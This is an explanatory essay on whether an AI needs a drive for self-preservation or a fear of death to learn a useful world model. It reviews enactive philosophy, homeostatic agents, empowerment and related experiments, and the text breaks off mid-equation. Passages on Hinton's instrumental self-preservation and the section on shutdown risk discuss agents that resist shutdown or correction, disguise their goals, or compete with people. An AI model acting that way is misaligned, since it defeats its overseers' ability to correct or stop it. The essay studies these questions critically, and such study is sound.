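# Does an AI Need a Fear of Death or a Drive for Self-Preservation to Learn a Useful World Model?

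## What exactly is being asked?

AI researchers disagree about whether a machine must have a stake in its own survival to learn how the world works. Some argue that broad, adaptable knowledge comes from being vulnerable and mortal, as all animals are. Others answer that pursuing goals, or just training on prediction, is enough without such a stake.

Much of the disagreement is about words. Some people use "self-preservation" to mean dread, while others mean a machine's habit of returning to its charger. An example helps separate these meanings. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to an office and can take either a short staircase, which may be broken, or a longer corridor, which is safe. If the staircase is sound, the robot arrives early. If it is broken, the robot falls, the parcel never arrives, and nobody can repair the robot or restore its software from a copy. The robot can also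 inspect the staircase first, which takes time.

*12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a similar robot. That robot may fall down the stairs if it takes the short way, and it can wear pads to soften the fall. It is given the odds of an accident, and damage counts in its decision as a low score on a scale from 0 to 100. In the example above, the state of the staircase is unknown, so the robot has to learn about the staircase as well as choose a route.

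### World models, and how a machine comes by one

A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of the agent's own actions. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Engineers may build the model as a separate component, or it may be implicit, spread through a system that nobody designed to contain one.

The term has looser and stricter uses. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, require prediction. They describe an environment by its transition function,

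$$P_{ss'}(a) = P(S_{t+1}=s' \mid A_t=a,\ S_t=s),$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ one step later. A world model is then any estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error stays within a bound $\epsilon$, so that $|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$. One entry in the robot's transition function is the chance that a step onto the staircase ends safely on the next stair. The stricter use suits the dispute better, because a picture of the present without any consequences in it would not help the robot to choose a route.

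Accuracy alone does not make such a model useful. Zhu gives the extreme case of a system that compresses each observation into a summary and then predicts the next summary. If the compression turns every observation into the same constant, the prediction is always right but worthless. It also matters what the model gets wrong. The robot can be badly wrong about the colour of the corridor walls without harm, but a small error about the staircase may make it lose the parcel.

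So a useful model must also support planning, which means the agent must be able to predict the results of actions it has not taken and compare them. Video prediction is often inadequate for this. A model trained on film of people using stairs learns what usually comes next, averaged over whatever those people did, and Zhu points out that this limits its value for choosing actions.

The model should also hold up in situations unlike those it was learned from. The case for mortality depends heavily on this requirement. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, begin by criticizing current systems for coping poorly when conditions change. They also include survival in their description of a world model, which for them predicts "whether the agent will remain able to continue acting and learning". It is sensible to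 want this from a robot's model. But predicting one's own end is different from caring about it, and a definition that treated them as the same would assume an answer before anyone had looked at the evidence.

In most current systems, a machine learns a world model by adjusting parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. When engineers train a network on prediction, it guesses the next video frame, word or sensor reading. The training procedure compares the guess with the real one and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many examples, the parameters reflect regularities in the data. The procedure doesn't require the network to act or have a goal, and it can use unlabelled video.

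Training on reward, which researchers call reinforcement learning, works on behaviour instead. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each time step. A policy is the rule by which it acts: in Zhu's formulation, a mapping from everything the agent has observed and done so far, together with its task, to a probability for each available action. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college in Indiana, give the simplest version of what the agent should maximise, the sum of rewards up to a final step $T$:

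$$R_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_T.$$

The training procedure changes the parameters to make actions that led to higher total reward more likely. It does not explicitly require a world model, but a policy may develop one if it cannot score well without it.

In both kinds of training, the training code computes a number that drives learning. A designer can include survival in that number, for instance by penalizing every fall, or leave it out. Survival may still matter indirectly, because an agent that acts also chooses much of its own data. A robot has no observations of a staircase to learn from if it never looks at one, and it stops collecting data altogether if a fall wrecks it.

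The wrecked robot is in a terminal state, a state after which the agent can no longer act or observe, such as death, destruction or permanent shutdown. Reinforcement learning uses the same phrase for something milder. Training is often divided into episodes, and when one ends, the simulator resets the agent and its surroundings. After a mortal ending, nothing outside the agent restores it. Christov-Moore and colleagues insist on this distinction, and *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), a study of simulated agents that can suffer damage and die, also makes it. The distinction matters greatly for learning, because a robot in a simulator can fall ten thousand times and learn from every fall, while an animal can't learn from a fall that kills it.

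### Four things that "self-preservation" can mean

Fear of death, in the ordinary sense, is a feeling. Fisher's *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* begins with his robot vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charging station without any sign of panic. He thinks a highly intelligent machine would come to know that it must end some day, because planning requires a sense of time, and the machine could infer its end from that and a little physical reasoning. Fear would also require feelings, and Fisher does not find it obvious that a fear of dying would come with intelligence. He also asks why a machine should fear being switched off if it could count on being switched on again. In people, he traces the fear to evolution, which favours those who live long enough to have children and raise them.

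Take the feeling away and a survival drive may remain: a disposition to value one's own continuation for its own sake. To say that a machine values something, in this sense, means only that its choices favour it. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, turns the idea into a formula. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the agent still exists at time $t$ and 0 if it does not. An agent with a survival drive then follows whichever policy gives the highest value of

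$$V_{\text{survival}} = \mathbb{E}\left[A_0 + \gamma A_1 + \gamma^2 A_2 + \dots\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes expected value, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A delivery robot with only this objective would avoid staircases that might be unsafe, but it would have little reason to deliver anything.

Instrumental self-preservation means protecting oneself only because continuing to operate helps to achieve some other goal. In Altman's definition the reward $r_t$ takes the place of $A_t$, the term for being alive:

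$$V_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right].$$

If the robot earns its reward by delivering parcels, it has a reason to stay in one piece, because a wrecked robot delivers none. (If a designer paid the reward simply for existing, the two formulas would coincide, so the distinction depends on what the reward counts.)

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has this kind of self-preservation in mind. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks a machine that cared about surviving would need a body whose parts depend on one another and can fail, and that it would care about existing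 before it cared about anyone's tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to Hinton's premise on the grounds that people fetch a cup of coffee without first making sure that nobody can stop them.

Mitchell is right that an agent does not automatically have an instrumental reason to keep itself running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an agent has this reason only when a policy that keeps it running has a higher expected value, with all downsides included, than one that accepts interruption. If the robot has delivered its last parcel, or a second robot can take over, accepting interruption may well have the higher expected value, but a robot with a survival drive would still favour continuing to run.

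In most situations, though, the two look the same from outside, as when both robots take the corridor. Altman tried to tell such agents apart by analysing a compressed encoding of their behaviour. In small simulated grids, where he had set each agent's objective himself, he reports perfect accuracy on 30 runs of each type, but also a 40 per cent false-alarm rate on one group of control agents. These results don't show that the method could identify the motives of a deployed system. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, nonetheless states without qualification that the self-protective behaviour of current AI agents comes from goal pursuit, not a survival instinct. A more cautious review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds that existing tests cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler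 patterns that the test scenario itself triggers.

Finally, survival pressure is a process outside the agent, not a motive within it. Natural selection, for example, removes agents that fail to survive, whatever they value. Imagine a company that scraps every robot that falls and copies the software of the others into new machines. After enough rounds, the fleet would probably avoid dangerous staircases, even if no robot valued its own continuation. Selection can also produce a survival drive accompanied by felt fear, and presumably did so in our ancestors. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun accept that history for animals but deny that it carries over to machines. They write that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

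### What it means not to care about ending

The case for mortality is aimed at an agent that is indifferent to termination. Such an agent gives no weight to whether it continues or ends, although some designs let it count the effects on its other goals. Under those designs, the indifferent robot still has a reason to avoid a fall, because it would lose the parcel. A stricter design would remove that reason too.

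An indifferent robot can still plan ahead, unlike a myopic one, which cares only about the immediate result of its next action. A myopic robot sees only that one step onto the staircase brings it closer to the office, while an indifferent robot can plan the whole route and tomorrow's deliveries. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach in its next step without having learned a world model. That result does not apply to indifferent agents that plan ahead.

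A robot that is indifferent to its own destruction, in the sense of giving it no weight in itself, can still predict correctly and in detail that the third stair will give way and wreck it. A robot with a strong survival drive but a poor world model will walk onto the same stair because it doesn't predict the collapse.

Having no goals is different again. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on evolution and AI, remarks that two equally smart entities could have totally different aims, or none, in which case they might just sit idle. A robot with no goals has no reason to prefer either route or to find anything out, whereas the indifferent robot still has parcels to deliver. But a system without goals can still contain a good world model if engineers trained it on prediction, because correcting its errors does not require it to want anything.

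### Three readings of "needed"

The claim that an AI needs a survival drive, felt fear or survival pressure to learn a useful world model can be about necessity, efficiency or origins. Later sections test each reading separately because different evidence is relevant to each.

The sentence could be a claim about necessity, meaning that no useful world model is possible without the drive. One clear counterexample would refute that. It could also be a claim about efficiency, meaning that learning is worse or slower without the drive. A single counterexample would not refute this second claim, so testing it requires comparing agents that differ only in what they have at stake. The result may differ between environments.

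The claim about origins is that animals came to have world models because they had to survive. This could be true even if engineers can build world models some other way, which is roughly what Zador and LeCun believe. Richens and colleagues add a version that requires no fear, in which death matters as a fact about the environment. They suggest that the risk of death may have kept animals from attempting a task repeatedly. An agent that must succeed the first time, across enough different tasks, has to know how its environment works.

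Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent with a homeostatic drive, a drive to keep internal variables such as energy within working range, must build rich causal models to last. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) propose, so far without experiments, that world models may emerge in agents that regulate themselves to avoid death. Neither claim implies that an agent without the drive must lack a world model, just as hunger leading people to learn to cook does not show that only hungry people can learn. Christov-Moore and colleagues come closer to the efficiency claim when they warn that agents which never face the conditions of embodiment may end up ill-equipped for open-ended environments. They come closest to claiming necessity when they say that useful flexibility is impossible without accepting the possibility of change for the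 worse, but this is a claim about vulnerability, and a robot can be vulnerable without any drive to preserve itself.

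## What is the argument that an agent must have something to lose?

The argument started in the philosophy of biology, with the question of why anything matters to an organism. Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about life in the 1960s, began with metabolism, the chemistry by which a living thing takes in matter and turns it into its own body. Unlike a stone, which can last without doing anything, a bacterium keeps losing material and falls apart unless it finds more outside itself. Jonas thought that this need turns the organism towards the world. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) quotes a passage in which he calls this attitude self-concern. On this view, sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because each affects whether it goes on existing.

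Scientists had usually treated such language as a figure of speech. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) traces this custom to Kant. On this view, the observer attributes purposes to the organism, and a bacterium only behaves as if it wanted sugar. Weber and Varela wanted to find real purposes in the organism itself. They started from autopoiesis, a term from Varela's earlier work with the biologist Humberto Maturana for a system that continuously produces its own parts.

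The enactive approach to the mind, which grew out of that work, treats thinking as part of how an organism maintains itself. But self-production only distinguishes a living cell from a dead one, and doesn't explain why a living cell should swim away from poison. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) list adaptivity and sense-making among the ideas that later writers added. An adaptive organism detects that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and changes its behavior to stay within them. Sense-making is the organism's resulting evaluation of its surroundings.

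Enactive writers use "precariousness" to mean that an organism can always cease to exist. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) analyses it in a very simple case, the glider in the Game of Life, which is a small pattern that travels across a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The paper distinguishes three kinds of fragility (systemic, processual and thermodynamic), so precariousness is probably not a single condition that a machine either meets or fails. *Mind the matter* (Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022) quotes Tom Froese, who calls precariousness "the original reason why things matter" to an individual being. It also cites the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that the problem with AI is that it "doesn't give a damn".

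But whether anything matters to a system is a separate question from how much it knows. Some of the enactive case against AI addresses only the first question. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that organisms use predictive models to pursue their own goals, while an algorithm's goals always come from outside. It concludes that an algorithm has no model of the world, only a model of something, such as the part of physical reality that makes up traffic. But if a self-driving car's software can predict how traffic will respond to the car, it has a world model, though perhaps a narrow one, even if a person chose the destination.

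*Glamour muscles* (2023) comes closer to a claim about learning. Engineers usually protect a machine by closing it off from everything except the few phenomena its function requires. A thermostat, for example, responds to temperature and almost nothing else. Opening a system to more of the world exposes it to things that could destroy it, but on this account the system needs that exposure to develop new traits, so protecting a machine limits what it can become.

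### From organisms to machines

Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio turned these ideas into an engineering proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and object that it doesn't specify whose goals. They argue that in a changing and unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of preserving itself, as organisms do through homeostasis. They expect such machines to have some equivalent of feeling and, more relevant to world models, to work better across a range of environments.

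Man and Damasio would start by making a robot vulnerable, with soft materials and a body that it has to keep within narrow limits. An engineer who wants a robust robot would usually add armour or computing power instead. Man and Damasio suggest that regulating its own body might give a machine a source of motivation and a way of evaluating what it does, similar to feelings. Their proposal is broader than a plan to program robots to fear death, which is how Futurism, a technology news site, reported it.

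In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, Kelkar (2021) gives fear a role and defines it as the expectation of future harm. An agent regulates fear as it would regulate its temperature, by acting until it expects to be safe. Kelkar also considers mortality one of the forces behind human creativity and industriousness, and says it is unclear whether artificial agents would achieve these without an overarching objective of self-preservation.

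It is also hard to say how vulnerable a machine would have to be. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), Damasio says that a computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity. He grants that someone could destroy a robot with an axe, but thinks that differs from the vulnerability of a body that grows, ages and declines. He agrees that engineers could program decay into a robot. His remarks suggest that having an off switch would not make a machine mortal in the sense he means, but he is talking about consciousness, so they don't settle what a robot needs in order to learn.

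Sims takes up Jonas's word and gives it a more technical meaning. Self-concern is a system's tendency, when something disturbs it, to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. It requires no beliefs, desires or self-awareness, which puts it close to a survival drive without any felt fear. Sims names three features that he thinks living systems need for it, though they may not be enough:

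- The system obtains its own energy and controls how it uses that energy, including to rebuild itself.
- Its outer surfaces carry information about the world and about its own condition at once. Pressure on a cell membrane indicates both that something is pushing and that the membrane may tear.
- Its parts share the fate of the whole. If every cell in a body competed with the others for resources, the body would no longer maintain itself, however well some cells did.

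Sims uses two examples to distinguish prediction from intelligence. In the first, a mouse always knows where a snake will strike next but always jumps to exactly that place, so it dies despite its perfect predictions. In the second, a machine recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Sims thinks both the mouse and the machine lack something central to intelligence.

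Perhaps it is, but the mouse still has an excellent model of the snake. It just has no tendency to use that model to stay alive. Sims accepts that existing AI architectures can accurately estimate states they have not yet encountered. He also considers the objection that a person can plan a suicide intelligently, and replies that intelligent behaviour only has to be of a kind that could serve self-maintenance, even if it doesn't on a given occasion. The argument supports a view about what counts as intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that an agent without self-concern would predict badly.

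### The fullest version, step by step

Christov-Moore, Damasio and colleagues try to supply that reason in a paper published in October 2025 and revised in 2026. They restate the older ideas in terms of reinforcement learning and argue from an agent's physical situation to the model it must have.

The argument begins with the fact that a physical agent is part of its environment. In most simulated training, much of the agent sits outside the simulated world. Nothing in a simulated maze can scratch the agent's camera or weaken its motors. A real delivery robot is made of the same kind of stuff as the building it moves through, so dust can block its camera and heat can slow its computer. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent is sensitive to a state of the world if that state changes the working of its sensors, its policy or its actuators (the parts, such as motors, that carry out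 actions). Sensitivity comes in degrees, and living things have a great deal of it.

The next step in the argument is drift. By the second law of thermodynamics, order decays unless something spends energy to maintain it, so a robot's battery drains and its joints wear. Some changes are harder to undo than others, and the paper measures irreversibility by the time and energy needed to undo them. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, while smashing the jar is not. A terminal state is the extreme case, one that the agent itself could not reverse with any reasonable amount of time or energy. Because of drift, an agent that does nothing will eventually reach a terminal state.

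They infer a homeostatic drive from this. The inference needs some care, because being exposed to decay does not create a drive to resist it. Rocks, for example, erode without having one. A robot without the drive would just wear out sooner than robots that had it. But an agent that lasts for a long time without outside help must behave as though it had the drive, whether that behaviour comes from evolution, a designer or some other goal.

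How should an agent with this drive behave over years, in surroundings that keep producing things nobody planned for? It cannot prepare for each danger separately. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose that it should keep as many futures as possible open and under its control, and they use empowerment as the measure. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, and Polani also worked on the new paper. In its standard form, the empowerment of an agent in state $s$ is

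$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right].$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that follows. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when many different outcomes can occur. The second is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is fixed, and subtracting it removes variety that the agent doesn't control. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ that the agent could use to choose its actions.

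Suppose the delivery robot stands at a junction where four actions lead reliably to four different corridors. Its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a motor fault makes it go the same way whether it tries to turn left or right, only three outcomes remain and its empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If the floor is so slippery that the robot slides into a random corridor whatever it does, it can still end up in any of the four, but its empowerment is zero. Empowerment is also zero once the robot is wrecked, because every action then leads to the same state.

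An agent that maximises empowerment therefore tends to avoid terminal states, even though the formula has no term for survival. This argument depends on a long time horizon. If the robot looks only one step ahead, it may treat the staircase as one more option. It may need to look further ahead to predict that a fall would remove all its options.

The last step connects empowerment to the world model. To calculate its empowerment directly, an agent needs the probability of each next state given each action, which is the transition function that a world model estimates. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that the model should be causal. A rule such as "turn left at the red door" fails if someone repaints the door, but knowledge of what doors, floors and motors do still applies in a different building. The model should also include other agents, since a colleague can hold a door open or leave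 a trolley in the corridor. The paper's claim to explain generalisation, the ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions, depends on this step.

This step is plausible, but it concerns only what the agent would need. An agent can badly need a model of its surroundings and still lack the data, memory or time to learn one.

### A model that includes the agent, and stress as a signal to revise it

If the agent is part of the world, a good model of the world has to include the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues require the model to track whether the sensors and actuators still work, how reliable the current policy is, and how far to trust its own predictions.

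The requirement is useful in practice. If the delivery robot's picture of a corridor becomes blurred, there may be smoke in the corridor or dirt on the lens. A robot whose model treats the camera as perfect can only conclude that the corridor has changed. If the model includes the camera, the robot can consider both explanations and choose a test, such as looking at something nearby. The model also matters for planning routes. A robot with fresh motors may be able to climb a steep ramp that it can't climb a year later, and it can take this into account only if its model tracks the state of the motors.

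The paper lists ways to build such conditions into simulations. For example, accumulated damage could make a sensor less precise, or a motor's strength could depend on how much energy is left. Agents in existing studies often have far simpler bodies. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, the agent's body is a single quantity that only declines, and the agent starts with a model of that decline. The study therefore doesn't show how an agent would manage if it had to learn how its own body works.

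The paper also proposes a rule for when to revise the world model. The agent continually predicts its integrity, meaning its ability to stay out of terminal states. A change in that prediction has positive valence if the outlook improves and negative valence if it worsens. When the outlook worsens and the agent can't fix the problem at once, the result is stress, which the paper treats as a signal that the world model, the policy or both need updating. Greater or longer-lasting stress should bring deeper changes. In a program, that could mean a higher learning rate, or random changes to the parameters in proportion to the stress, so that the agent tries things it normally wouldn't. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that highly evolved animals seem to work similarly, with severe stress making established habits and beliefs easier to change.

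This rule is appealing because an agent cannot investigate every wrong prediction, and the rule directs its limited resources to the ones that endanger it. But the rule depends on the agent's own forecast of danger, which comes from the model that may be wrong. A robot that mistakenly believes the staircase is sound registers no stress as it steps onto it. Stress will also never reveal an error that has no bearing on survival, such as a mistake about which office a parcel is for, although ordinary prediction error would.

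### Horibe and Yoshida's mortal agent

Christov-Moore and colleagues describe what an agent should learn but don't specify a network that would learn it. Horibe and Yoshida sketch one, which they call a mortal agent. They treat avoiding death as the most fundamental goal of life, from which other goals such as finding food or escaping predators arise. Other researchers have written motives such as curiosity into the reward, for example by rewarding the agent for novelty. Horibe and Yoshida hope that a single homeostatic reward will produce curiosity and a world model without anyone specifying either.

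Horibe and Yoshida's design combines two existing methods. Homeostatic reinforcement learning rewards an agent for keeping its internal variables in range. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network on many related tasks until it can work out a new one quickly, using only its memory of the last few steps. That requires a recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next. The network receives its current observation, last action and last reward. They note that a homeostatic agent already receives three similar signals, about the outside world, its own movements and its internal condition. Adding recurrent connections might therefore be enough to give it the same ability to learn.

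In earlier experiments by Jane Wang and colleagues, networks with no separate world model or planning procedure behaved as if they were using a model of the task. Horibe and Yoshida conclude that a world model can form implicitly inside a network, and they hypothesise that this would also happen in a mortal agent.

This proposal is a hypothesis and an architecture that no experiment has tested yet. The evidence borrowed from Wang's networks supports it less than it may seem to, since those networks earned their rewards by doing well at tasks and had no body to maintain. If anything, those results suggest that memory and a variety of tasks can produce an implicit model without mortality. The proposal's new claim, that homeostasis alone could replace all other motives, has no support so far.

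A programmer still has to choose which internal variables the mortal agent regulates and what range is acceptable, so Man and Damasio's question about whose goals these are applies to it too. Sims recognizes this problem and thinks homeostatic designs will produce real self-concern only if agents can go beyond the values their designers gave them.

### The argument in premises

Nobody in this literature sets out the whole argument as a list. Assembled from these sources and made as strong as possible, it looks like this:

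1. A physical agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its actuators and its policy.
2. Unless it acts, such an agent drifts towards terminal states, from which it cannot recover.
3. To continue for long under these conditions, it must have a drive to maintain itself.
4. Over long horizons in an open-ended environment, the best way to serve that drive is to keep many controllable futures open.
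5. Keeping them open requires a causal model of the agent itself, the world and other agents.
6. No other source of pressure would lead an agent to learn such a model.
7. Therefore an agent must have something to lose in order to learn a useful world model.

The argument depends most on its sixth premise. Without it, the other premises show at most that mortality is one way to acquire a world model, and pursuing some other goal or training on prediction might be another.

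This premise also has the least direct support. Christov-Moore and colleagues never state it, and their warning about agents without embodiment is a weaker claim. Kelkar says the matter is unclear. The view that an algorithm can have no goals of its own would not establish the premise, because an algorithm may still need knowledge to pursue a goal that came from someone else. A defender could say that a machine that seems to have knowledge without being mortal, such as a language model, only got that knowledge from living people. That reply answers an apparent counterexample but isn't an argument for the premise.

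### Why irreversible mistakes matter

The argument is strongest when errors can be permanent, because learning by trial and error depends on being able to try again after a mistake. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that later learning cannot undo an action that closes off the agent's future. When an action might do that, the agent has to judge it correctly beforehand, and if it has never tried the action, it can only do so with a model that predicts the outcome.

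Suppose that each step on a certain kind of staircase has a 2 per cent chance of causing a fall that destroys the robot. In a simulator that resets the robot after each fall, 10,000 steps will include about 200 falls, which is plenty for estimating the risk. On a real staircase, the robot's chance of surviving 50 steps is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. If it survives, its data will contain 50 safe steps and no falls, just as they would if the staircase were safe. However many steps it takes, it can never learn from its own fatal fall.

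So the robot has to learn about the danger in some other way. It might notice that the stair bends, remember how a weak shelf bent before it broke, and infer that the stair may break too. This takes knowledge that carries over from one situation to another, so the point about irreversibility supports the fifth premise well. It also explains why memorised habits are not enough, since the experiences that form them never include a fatal one.

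An agent can learn directly from experiences short of death, such as a dented wheel, a narrow escape, or a motor that never quite recovers. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow for this by treating irreversibility as a matter of degree, with the terminal state at the far end, and they expect agents to become cautious through direct experience of irreversible losses. On that account, agents learn mostly from being vulnerable, and mortality explains why what they learn is important. But a robot cautious enough to keep well away from anything doubtful will also learn less about it.

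The point about irreversible mistakes doesn't establish the sixth premise. A robot that cares only about its deliveries has just as much need to be right about the staircase. For the argument to work, a mistake must permanently destroy something that matters to the agent's objective, which need not be its own survival. Agents can also learn about fatal mistakes without making them. Engineers can let thousands of simulated copies fall, or give one robot the records of others that fell.

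Defenders can reasonably reply that a simulator contains only the dangers someone thought to include, while an open-ended world keeps producing others, which Christov-Moore and colleagues call unknown unknowns. An agent that has always relied on resets may be helpless when it first meets one of these. Experiments are needed to find out whether mortal agents do better in such cases.

### The risk that such an agent resists shutdown

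Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. But they argue that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world, with nothing to lose in it, may be more dangerous. They also suggest that vulnerable agents may be more corrigible (willing to accept correction) because they would share some of our priorities.

Their reasons are based on empowerment. If other agents help to keep an agent's options open, it has an interest in protecting those agents, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself. They also expect an agent that understands irreversibility to avoid drastic gambles. Neither effect is certain. One of the studies they cite found that agents that could observe a partner's condition did not care for the partner unless the researchers made that condition part of the agents' own drive. That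 suggests designers would have to build in concern for others and could not count on shared vulnerability to produce it.

The appeal to irreversibility can also work against those who make it. In the paper's terms, a terminal state has zero empowerment and infinite irreversibility, so an agent deeply averse to irreversible events would have more reason to object to its own permanent shutdown than to almost anything else people might do to it.

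Sims, who also favours building self-concern into machines, is more worried about this. Animals hide and feign death to survive, and he thinks a self-concerned machine might similarly disguise its immediate goals to protect its long-term goal of maintaining itself. It might also compete with people for resources. He leaves open the question of how designers could prevent that without giving up self-concern.

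## Has pressure to survive been shown to improve what agents learn?

If mortality helps agents learn, agents that can die should end up with better world models than agents that can't. A fair test would measure what an agent knows rather than how long it survives, because an agent can survive for a long time on a few good habits. For example, researchers could check its predictions about actions it has never taken. The test would also need a control agent that has the same body, sensors and feedback but can continue after it fails. Without that control, the mortal agent might do better only because its body provides extra information, such as an energy reading.

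Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a framework for studying mortal agents. Several groups have already built simpler agents that must regulate something. Evolutionary theorists have studied the related question of whether natural selection favours organisms that perceive the world accurately.

### A classifier affected by what it sees

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) applies the idea of a vulnerable machine to a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each digit affects the network, rather as food or poison would, by changing its learning rate. This is the size of the adjustment the network makes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate, and the digits 5 to 9 raise it. A network with a high learning rate quickly picks up new rules but also quickly forgets old ones.

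About once every 100 images, the network can "ingest" the current digit or refuse it. To decide, the program runs two simulations of the network learning from its most recent images, one at the current learning rate and one at the rate that ingesting the digit would produce. If the changed rate gives better accuracy on those images, the network ingests the digit.

The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 now counted as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. They made between 0 and 500 swaps in each pass through the training data, or at most one swap for every 100 images. For comparison, they trained one network with a constant learning rate and another whose rate drifted at random, and they averaged 20 runs of each. They repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing.

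When the labels never changed, the constant network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse, up to about 10 swaps per pass. At 500 swaps, the constant network did little better than guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also did well on average when calm periods alternated with periods of rapid change. But it raised its learning rate during rapid change and hardly lowered it afterwards, which may explain its relatively poor results in some later calm periods.

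The homeostatic network learned better under rapid change, as measured by the accuracy of its answers, not how long it lasted. But it only had to name pictures, so the experiment didn't test whether it could predict the results of actions, which a world model must do to be useful for planning.

It is also doubtful that vulnerability caused the improvement. A high learning rate is useful when labels keep changing, and the homeostatic network could find one while the constant network could not. A network with nothing at stake could also have found one by regularly trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower rate and keeping whichever worked best. Man and colleagues did not include that control or compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically, although they argue that methods that accumulate past adjustments are unsuitable when the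 right answers keep changing.

The network was not very vulnerable either. In the published pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it. If the network classifies a 3 as an 8, it tests a higher learning rate, and if it accepts the change, the rate rises. A misread digit can therefore lead the network to test an unhelpful change, but the digit has no harmful effect of its own, as a poisonous mushroom does on an animal that mistakes it for an edible one. No learning rate ends the run, so the network cannot die. The experiment is good evidence that a learner should adjust its own learning rate, but much weaker evidence that it should be vulnerable.

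In 2000, Di Paolo simulated robots that moved towards light, and whose networks could rewire themselves to recover this behaviour after he inverted their visual field. Man and colleagues object that in such systems a designer labels some internal values "homeostatic" and programs the system to keep them in range, without exposing the system's own workings to the results of its actions. Their own network has a little more of this exposure, because its decisions change how it learns.

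### Simulated animals that have to eat

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives the agent a body that runs down. Let $d_t$ measure how far the agent's internal state is from its ideal at time $t$. The agent's reward for a step is the improvement during that step,

$$r_{t+1} = k\,(d_t - d_{t+1}),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. Eating when hungry earns a reward, and eating when full earns a penalty. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*, compared several rewards from the literature and found that this type worked best. Their trained agents changed their behaviour with their internal condition, and one with vision paid most attention to features that mattered in its survival environment.

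In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) used the same type of reward to train a simulated four-legged animal. It controlled eight joints and needed two nutrients, red and blue, which it got by walking up to coloured balls. In the basic version, each nutrient level fell by 0.00015 per step, and a ball added 0.1. The animal died if either level went more than 1 above or below the ideal. At 20 steps per second, an animal that started at the ideal level and ate nothing would last about five and a half minutes. One ball offset about 33 seconds of nutrient loss.

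The researchers tested whether such agents balance their diets as real animals do when the available food has the wrong mix of nutrients. Some animals overeat one nutrient to get enough of another, and some accept a shortage. By changing the simulated metabolism, the researchers reproduced three patterns that biologists have described. The learning algorithm, PPO, adjusts behaviour directly without building a separate model of the environment. The study was about foraging and wasn't designed to test whether the agents' networks contained an implicit model.

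It is worth asking how much work death does in this design. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total reward (leaving out $k$ and some small costs for effort and posture) is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(d_t-d_{t+1}) = d_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}d_t .$$

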